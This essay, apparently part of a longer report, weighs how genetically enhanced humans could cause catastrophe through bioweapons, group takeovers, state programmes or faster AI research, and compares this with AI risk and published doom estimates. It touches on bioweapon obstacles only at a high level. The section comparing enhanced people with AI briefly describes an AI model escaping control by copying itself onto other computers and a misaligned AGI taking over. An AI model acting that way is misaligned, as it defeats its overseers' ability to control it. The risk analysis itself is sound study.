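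None of this applies to a child who gains 7 IQ points and remains well within the human range. Someone 7 standard deviations above average would be outside it, but could presumably still make promises and answer for breaking them. People could come to believe that such a person has a higher status, whether or not it exists. Slaveholders and aristocrats claimed to be naturally superior without a gap in ability as large as 50 IQ points to support the claim.

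## How enhanced people could cause a catastrophe

Slaveholders and aristocrats did great harm because they believed they were superior and also had power. Enhanced people would also need some kind of power to cause a catastrophe, meaning death or lasting loss of freedom on the scale of a society or humanity. One of them might build a weapon, a group might take over a government, or a state might raise enhanced people to help it dominate its rivals. They could also contribute to a catastrophe by accident, through research meant to be useful.

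### One person with a dangerous technology

Theodore Kaczynski scored 167 on an IQ test as a boy, entered Harvard at 16 and was teaching mathematics at Berkeley at 25. He later moved to a cabin in Montana, and between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs, hoping to help bring down industrial society. They killed three people. The FBI caught him after his brother recognised his ideas in a manifesto that newspapers had printed. Despite his intelligence and intentions, he couldn't have killed millions of people with home-made bombs.

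To do much worse, a person would need something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered virus. They would need the skill and materials to make it, and enough secrecy to finish. *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race* (Biberman and Moreno, 2024) warns that destruction on a nuclear scale is "fast becoming as accessible as a cyberattack."

Terrorist attacks with biological and chemical weapons have so far fallen far short of a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and its own laboratories, tried botulinum toxin and anthrax without killing anyone, partly because its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. It then killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An enhanced microbiologist would probably not have chosen the wrong strain, so higher intelligence could remove one of the obstacles the sect faced.

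Greater intelligence would be less help in obtaining materials. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers' orders, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs vet their staff. But vetting can fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for years, posted the letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Enhancement research could also make biological weapons easier to build before any enhanced child is born. *Downside risks of genomic selection* notes that laboratories might develop viruses to carry DNA into cells, or ways to synthesise whole genomes, and that someone could misuse either.

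Persson and Savulescu's case for moral enhancement, described earlier, depends on destruction being easier than protection. They point out that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while very few drivers will ever have the chance to save as many. An attacker also needs to succeed only once. Suppose that each person able to build a catastrophic weapon has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it successfully:

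| People able to build the weapon | Chance of a catastrophe per year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 39% |
| 100,000 | about 10% | 99% |

The philosopher Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that Persson and Savulescu overstated the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalued its benefits. She argued that faster science would also produce better protection and that moral enhancement itself depends on scientific progress, so holding science back would leave humanity with the dangers it already has. Persson and Savulescu answered that even a very small risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight.

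The table assumes that defences stay the same, which Fenton disputes. If the same enhanced scientists improved vaccines, air filters and disease monitoring so much that only one in a hundred of those attacks still succeeded, 100,000 capable people would be no more dangerous than 1,000 are without the improvements. But defences would have to improve a hundredfold just to keep the risk from rising, and be in place before the first attack. A participant in an online discussion of enhancement described the worst case, in which there is an easy way to destroy the world that only people above a certain IQ can find. Anyone who created many such people would have to hope that the decent majority could stop the rest.

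AI may make this question less important. A child conceived now would finish a doctorate in the 2050s. If by then AI systems can teach anyone to make a virus, one more brilliant biologist will add little to the danger.

### A group that takes power

Benson-Tilsen doubts that a lone genius could destroy the world, and argued in the same discussion that harm on that scale takes many people acting together. A group of enhanced friends, like the one the critic imagined, could act together in this way. To take over, its members would have to develop a common aim, reach positions that other people depend on, and keep those positions when others tried to remove them.

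*Downside risks of genomic selection* suggests that enhanced people could turn against everyone else if they no longer needed anyone outside their group. People may be kind because they depend on one another, and may become cruel once they don't. This is a conjecture, but the Swiss experiments, in which power made leaders more selfish, give it some support.

A group can also do damage without being cruel. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes an early generation of enhanced people who talk mostly to one another, come to share the same mistakes and stop noticing each other's flaws. The public might trust them too much because they are usually right. They could then persuade a government to allow something reckless that any one of them would have reconsidered if they had worked among sceptical colleagues.

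Fear could also start a conflict. In 2002 George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who work on law and bioethics, predicted that genetically altered "posthumans" would probably regard ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. They warned that ordinary people might anticipate this and kill the posthumans first, and they called for an international treaty to ban cloning and inheritable genetic changes.

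The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in 2005 that enhancement would more likely produce a continuum of people than two species, and that modern societies already keep people of very different abilities under the same laws. The point about a continuum is weak if enhancement adds 50 IQ points, because the two groups would then overlap little. The point about laws is stronger, though laws have often failed to protect minorities, and majorities have repeatedly attacked successful ones, such as the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire and the Jews of Europe. If the first enhanced people numbered a few thousand, they would be more likely to be the victims of a conflict with unenhanced people than the winners.

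Millidge worries about a slower takeover that could happen without anyone plotting it. If enhanced people do most of the important research and run the most productive companies, everyone else will come to depend on their decisions. Ordinary people could gradually lose influence, with no single event to vote on or resist.

British rule in India shows how few people can govern a large population. Around 1900, roughly a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service administered nearly 300 million people. An army backed them, but most of its soldiers were Indian, as were nearly all the clerks and police. British rule became much harder to maintain once large numbers of Indians refused to cooperate. An enhanced elite would be vulnerable to the same kind of refusal as long as it needed ordinary people's work.

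### A state that raises an enhanced elite

A government could try to produce a capable and united group. A commenter on *Genomic emancipation* feared that a dictatorship or cult would create impressionable children to brainwash, or psychopaths for its army. A state that wanted an advantage over its rivals would find scientists, engineers and intelligence officers more useful.

The state would need a method that works, women to carry the children, and schools to train them. It would also need to stay in power for about 20 years before it saw much benefit, and to keep the loyalty of the people it had raised. A ruler who wanted results sooner would do better to invest in AI.

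Voters can stop such a programme if the government has to face elections. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, believed that intelligence was largely inherited. In 1984 his government gave some children of graduate mothers priority in school admissions to encourage those mothers to have more children. The policy was very unpopular. The governing party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points in that year's election, and the government dropped the policy in 1985.

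Foreign governments would find it harder to intervene. One defender of enhancement points out that ordinary laboratories anywhere can do the research, without a giant data centre that an enemy could bomb. Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong enhancement could become technically feasible in five to ten years for $200 million to $1 billion, which many states could afford. The bans on germline modification that Darnovsky and Hosman counted would not stop a government willing to change or ignore its own law. Thousands of unusual children would be much harder to hide than a laboratory, but the programme would already have succeeded by the time they attracted attention.

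Another participant thought that videos of astonishing six-year-olds would be enough to start an international arms race. A rival that started then would be at least six years behind, so for some years the first state would have enhanced adults while the rival had only children. The rival might cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack before its disadvantage grew. *Downside risks of genomic selection* lists war between states over the technology as one of the dangers.

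*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that governments might rush to build AGI if they thought another country's enhanced people would overtake them. AI systems take far less time to develop than children take to grow up, so an enhancement programme could lead to a catastrophe while its children were still at school.

### Well-meaning people who speed up dangerous research

According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen took it for granted that more human brainpower is good until several people asked whether it would just produce more people who build dangerous AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the reasons to think it would. Benson-Tilsen considers many of them false or overstated but says some "give me some real pause."

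The most serious reason is that very intelligent people would do most to speed up the kind of AI research that is much harder to regulate. Some AI progress comes from using proven ideas to train much larger systems. This requires data centres, which governments can detect through their use of power and chips. Other progress comes from new theory, which depends more on difficult ideas and requires only ordinary computers and people to talk to.

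That is a particular problem for the plan to raise enhanced AI safety researchers, which makes sense only if governments or companies hold AI back for decades, probably by limiting data centres. The limits would work as long as powerful AI required enormous amounts of computing, but an enhanced theorist might discover how to build it with much less.

Helping safety research and AI development equally would not be enough either. The figures in this table are invented to show why:

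| Task | Years needed without enhancement | Years needed if research goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Build AGI | 20 | 10 |
| Learn how to make it safe | 30 | 15 |
| Pass and enforce effective laws | 15 | 15 |

Without enhancement, the laws are in place five years before AGI arrives. If research goes twice as fast, they come five years too late, because lawmakers still need time to understand the danger, overcome lobbying and negotiate with other countries. Safety research finishes after AGI arrives in both cases. To finish first, it would have to speed up more than one and a half times as much as AI development.

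Some defenders of enhancement expect extra intelligence to help AI safety more than AI development. One argued that companies already know how to make AI more powerful by small steps, whereas nobody knows how to make it safe. In an essay, Benson-Tilsen partly agrees, but adds that AI development can also use people who are merely very clever, while safety research benefits mainly from the extremely intelligent. By the earlier estimate, only about one enhanced child in 20,000 would be 7 SD above average, and AI companies could employ many of the others.

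The essay also compares humanity to a three-year-old who suddenly becomes as strong as an adult. This would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, in which case little harm would follow. Selection for IQ might similarly make people more capable without making them wiser.

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb show how good intentions can lead to a result that people regret. Leo Szilard helped start the American effort in 1939 because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. About 70 scientists signed it, but it never reached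 Truman, and the physicists who had made the bomb possible no longer had the power to decide whether it was used.

Scientists can hold back earlier than that. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers mostly complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar the next year. The field was small, and most of the people who could do the experiments knew one another. Enhanced theorists working separately in many countries might be harder to persuade, especially if companies offered them large sums to continue.

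### How many dangerous people a large programme would produce

The number of enhanced people matters in all these cases. If Millidge's trillion-dollar programme produced 10 million people a year at $100,000 each, and 1% of them were dangerous, it would add 100,000 dangerous people every year. If 10% were dangerous, as Millidge imagines elsewhere, it would add a million a year.

Researchers class roughly 1% of ordinary adults as psychopaths, and most of them never kill anyone. If that 1% counts as dangerous, the roughly 130 million children born each year already include about 1.3 million dangerous people. The programme would matter because it would make many more dangerous people highly intelligent. Without enhancement, about 60,000 of the children born each year would be expected to have an IQ above 150, including about 600 dangerous ones. If enhancement raised the average IQ of the programme's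 10 million children to 150, half of them would exceed that level, including 50,000 dangerous ones, more than 80 times as many.

Producing 10 million children a year would require technologies that do not exist. Nobody can yet make human eggs from ordinary cells, so each egg has to come from a woman's ovaries, and a round of IVF usually yields only ten or fifteen. Artificial wombs are even further away. Millidge knows of no animal that has developed in one from fertilisation to birth. Without artificial wombs, women would have to carry all 10 million children each year, about one in thirteen of the world's births.

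The price is also very uncertain. Millidge based the estimate of $100,000 per child on the present cost of IVF and surrogacy, and admits that it could be too high or too low. Making and testing millions of eggs and embryos would cost more than ordinary IVF, while automation and artificial wombs could remove most of today's expenses. The estimate also leaves out the cost of raising the children, which Millidge expects someone to pay. A middle-income American family spends roughly $300,000 on a child by the age of 17, so a sponsor that also covered this cost could afford only a quarter as many children.

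| Assumptions | Enhanced children per year | Dangerous people per year at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Millidge's figures | 10 million | 100,000 |
| The sponsor also pays $300,000 to raise each child | 2.5 million | 25,000 |
| Parents use enhancement in every IVF birth, at roughly today's numbers | 1 million | 10,000 |
| The sponsor hires 50,000 surrogates | 50,000 | 500 |
| A programme for AI safety researchers | 1,000 | 10 |

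A single sponsor would make the larger numbers more dangerous. If one government or company chose the genetic score, ran the schools and decided where the children lived, a mistake in any of the three could affect every child, and the children would know one another. A million children born to separate families would have different genes, upbringings and loyalties, so the 10,000 dangerous ones would mostly be strangers with different aims. They could still act alone or join existing gangs and armies, but they would find it much harder to conspire together.

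Millidge also expects the enhanced population to reinvest its wealth in producing more people like itself. The programme could then grow very quickly if artificial wombs worked. With ordinary pregnancies, growth would depend on how many children people wanted. If every couple in a group of 1,000 had four children, and their descendants did the same, the group would double each generation and take about ten generations, or more than 250 years, to reach a million.

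### Why enhanced people would be less dangerous than AI

An AI company can start a thousand copies of a trained model within hours, while a thousand enhanced people would need a thousand pregnancies and about 20 years. That delay would give people a long warning. A dangerous enhanced person who went into hiding also couldn't make copies of themselves, whereas an AI model that escapes human control may be able to copy itself onto other computers.

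Biology also limits how far people can improve. Nobody can give a person a brain ten times the size, the way a company can give an AI system ten times as much computing power, and the existing gene pool sets a limit too. An enhanced person could not quickly become cleverer by rewriting their own genome, so further genetic improvement would have to come in their children.

A critic replied that humans could not rapidly improve themselves either, yet they still came to dominate the apes. This is a fair warning about the long run, and one developer of embryo editing accepts that improvement over several generations would be a concern. But ordinary people could vote alongside enhanced people, learn their languages and marry into their families, none of which apes could do with humans. The process would also take centuries if it resembled the human past, which leaves more time to react than AI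 development does.

Enhanced people would need the same air, water and food as everyone else, whereas an AI might do well on a planet where people can't live. This makes enhanced people less likely to destroy the environment, but it does not protect the people they share that environment with. European settlers had the same needs as the peoples they displaced, and wanted their land for that reason. The settlers' advantages were guns, numbers and immunity to their own diseases, not greater intelligence. Settlers from Britain reached Tasmania in 1803, and within about thirty years violence and disease had reduced its several thousand Aboriginal inhabitants to a few hundred.

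One advocate of enhancement argues that it would be very bad if enhanced people killed everyone else, but the future would still be human. That matters to someone whose main fear is that machines will replace humanity. Some critics, by contrast, would rather have an indifferent AI kill everyone than live under an all-powerful human who enjoyed cruelty. A defender replied that people do not seem to become more sadistic as they become more intelligent and have more options. This fits the evidence that callousness is slightly less common among intelligent people.

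### Whether 99% of people are harmless

Benson-Tilsen's guess that about 99% of people are kind or at least harmless was part of an argument that enhanced people are in a different category of danger from AI. The people who disputed the number were often measuring something else:

| Estimate | What the person was estimating |
|---|---|
| About 99% | People who would not actively do harm even if they could |
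| 90% at most | The same, allowing for psychopaths and narcissists |
| 97% | People who are not sociopaths |
| About 60% | People inclined to avoid teaming up with sociopaths |
| 80% at most | Americans who would not support harming the critic or the critic's allies |
| 25–30% | People the critic would trust with an obedient superhuman AI |
| 5% at most | People who could have such an AI without risking a future worse than extinction |

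All of these are guesses, but the gap between 97% and 60% is important. Among 1,000 enhanced people, those figures would give 30 sociopaths and as many as 400 people willing to work with them. A coalition that included ordinary, ambitious people would be much harder to stop than a few lone sociopaths, and the share of sociopaths is a poor guide to how often such coalitions would form.

The critics' main evidence was the wars and genocides of the twentieth century. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years. People of ordinary intelligence organised both, and most of those who took part were not psychopaths. This is strong evidence that human beings can cause a catastrophe for a whole society, whatever share of individuals are harmless.

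Past wars are weaker evidence about extinction than about smaller catastrophes. One critic conceded that conflicts between humans do not threaten the species, or even billions of people, in the way that AI does. Wars normally have survivors because the winners want to live and usually have some use for the losers. A war fought with engineered viruses might be an exception, because the viruses could spread beyond anyone's control.

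Another critic mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, whose fraud cost customers billions of dollars. Benson-Tilsen dismissed such cases as tiny compared with AI killing everyone. The critic answered that the failures of present AI systems are also tiny by that measure, but researchers still learn from them. The critic also asked why, if 99% of people are harmless, the heads of leading AI companies were taking risks that many in that discussion considered reckless. Benson-Tilsen agreed that large organisations are a serious problem but did not think their leaders' intelligence was the cause. This means the companies and governments that enhanced people join may matter more than how many enhanced people are cruel.

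### Whether anyone has estimated the probability

The same critic wanted someone with a good forecasting record to spend a few hours estimating the chance of doom from very intelligent people and from very intelligent AI, then publish the estimates and invite criticism. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an estimate for enhanced people.

There are many estimates of the risk from AI. *My p(doom) is 17.42%* breaks the danger into separate questions, such as whether people could identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over, and gives a probability for each. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecaster with a strong record gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. These estimates vary widely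 and predate much of the recent progress in AI, but readers can at least see where the forecasters differ.

A possible starting point for estimating this risk comes from a study of AI. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collected estimates of the share of species that die out when a more capable species appears, including large animals after humans arrived and island birds after people introduced mammals. The estimates run from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. Enhanced people would belong to the same species as ordinary people and have unenhanced parents, so the history of stronger and weaker peoples is a closer comparison than the animal cases critics of enhancement often use. Nobody seems to have estimated a similar rate from that history.

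An estimate could begin by splitting one danger, a takeover by an enhanced group, into steps. The percentages here are illustrations, not forecasts, and each applies only if the previous steps have happened:

| Step | Optimistic guess | Pessimistic guess |
|---|---|---|
| A large programme produces adults this century | 10% | 30% |
| Many of them form a united group | 20% | 50% |
| The group tries to take power | 10% | 30% |
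| It succeeds and causes a catastrophe | 10% | 30% |
| All four | 0.02% | 1.35% |

No single guess differs by more than a factor of three between the optimistic and pessimistic sets, but the results differ by a factor of almost 70. *New cause area* estimates that making strong enhancement available ten years sooner would reduce existential risk by "a percentage point or something." That benefit is 50 times as large as the risk of a takeover under the optimistic guesses, but smaller than that risk under the pessimistic ones, even before adding the risks from weapons, rival states and faster AI research.
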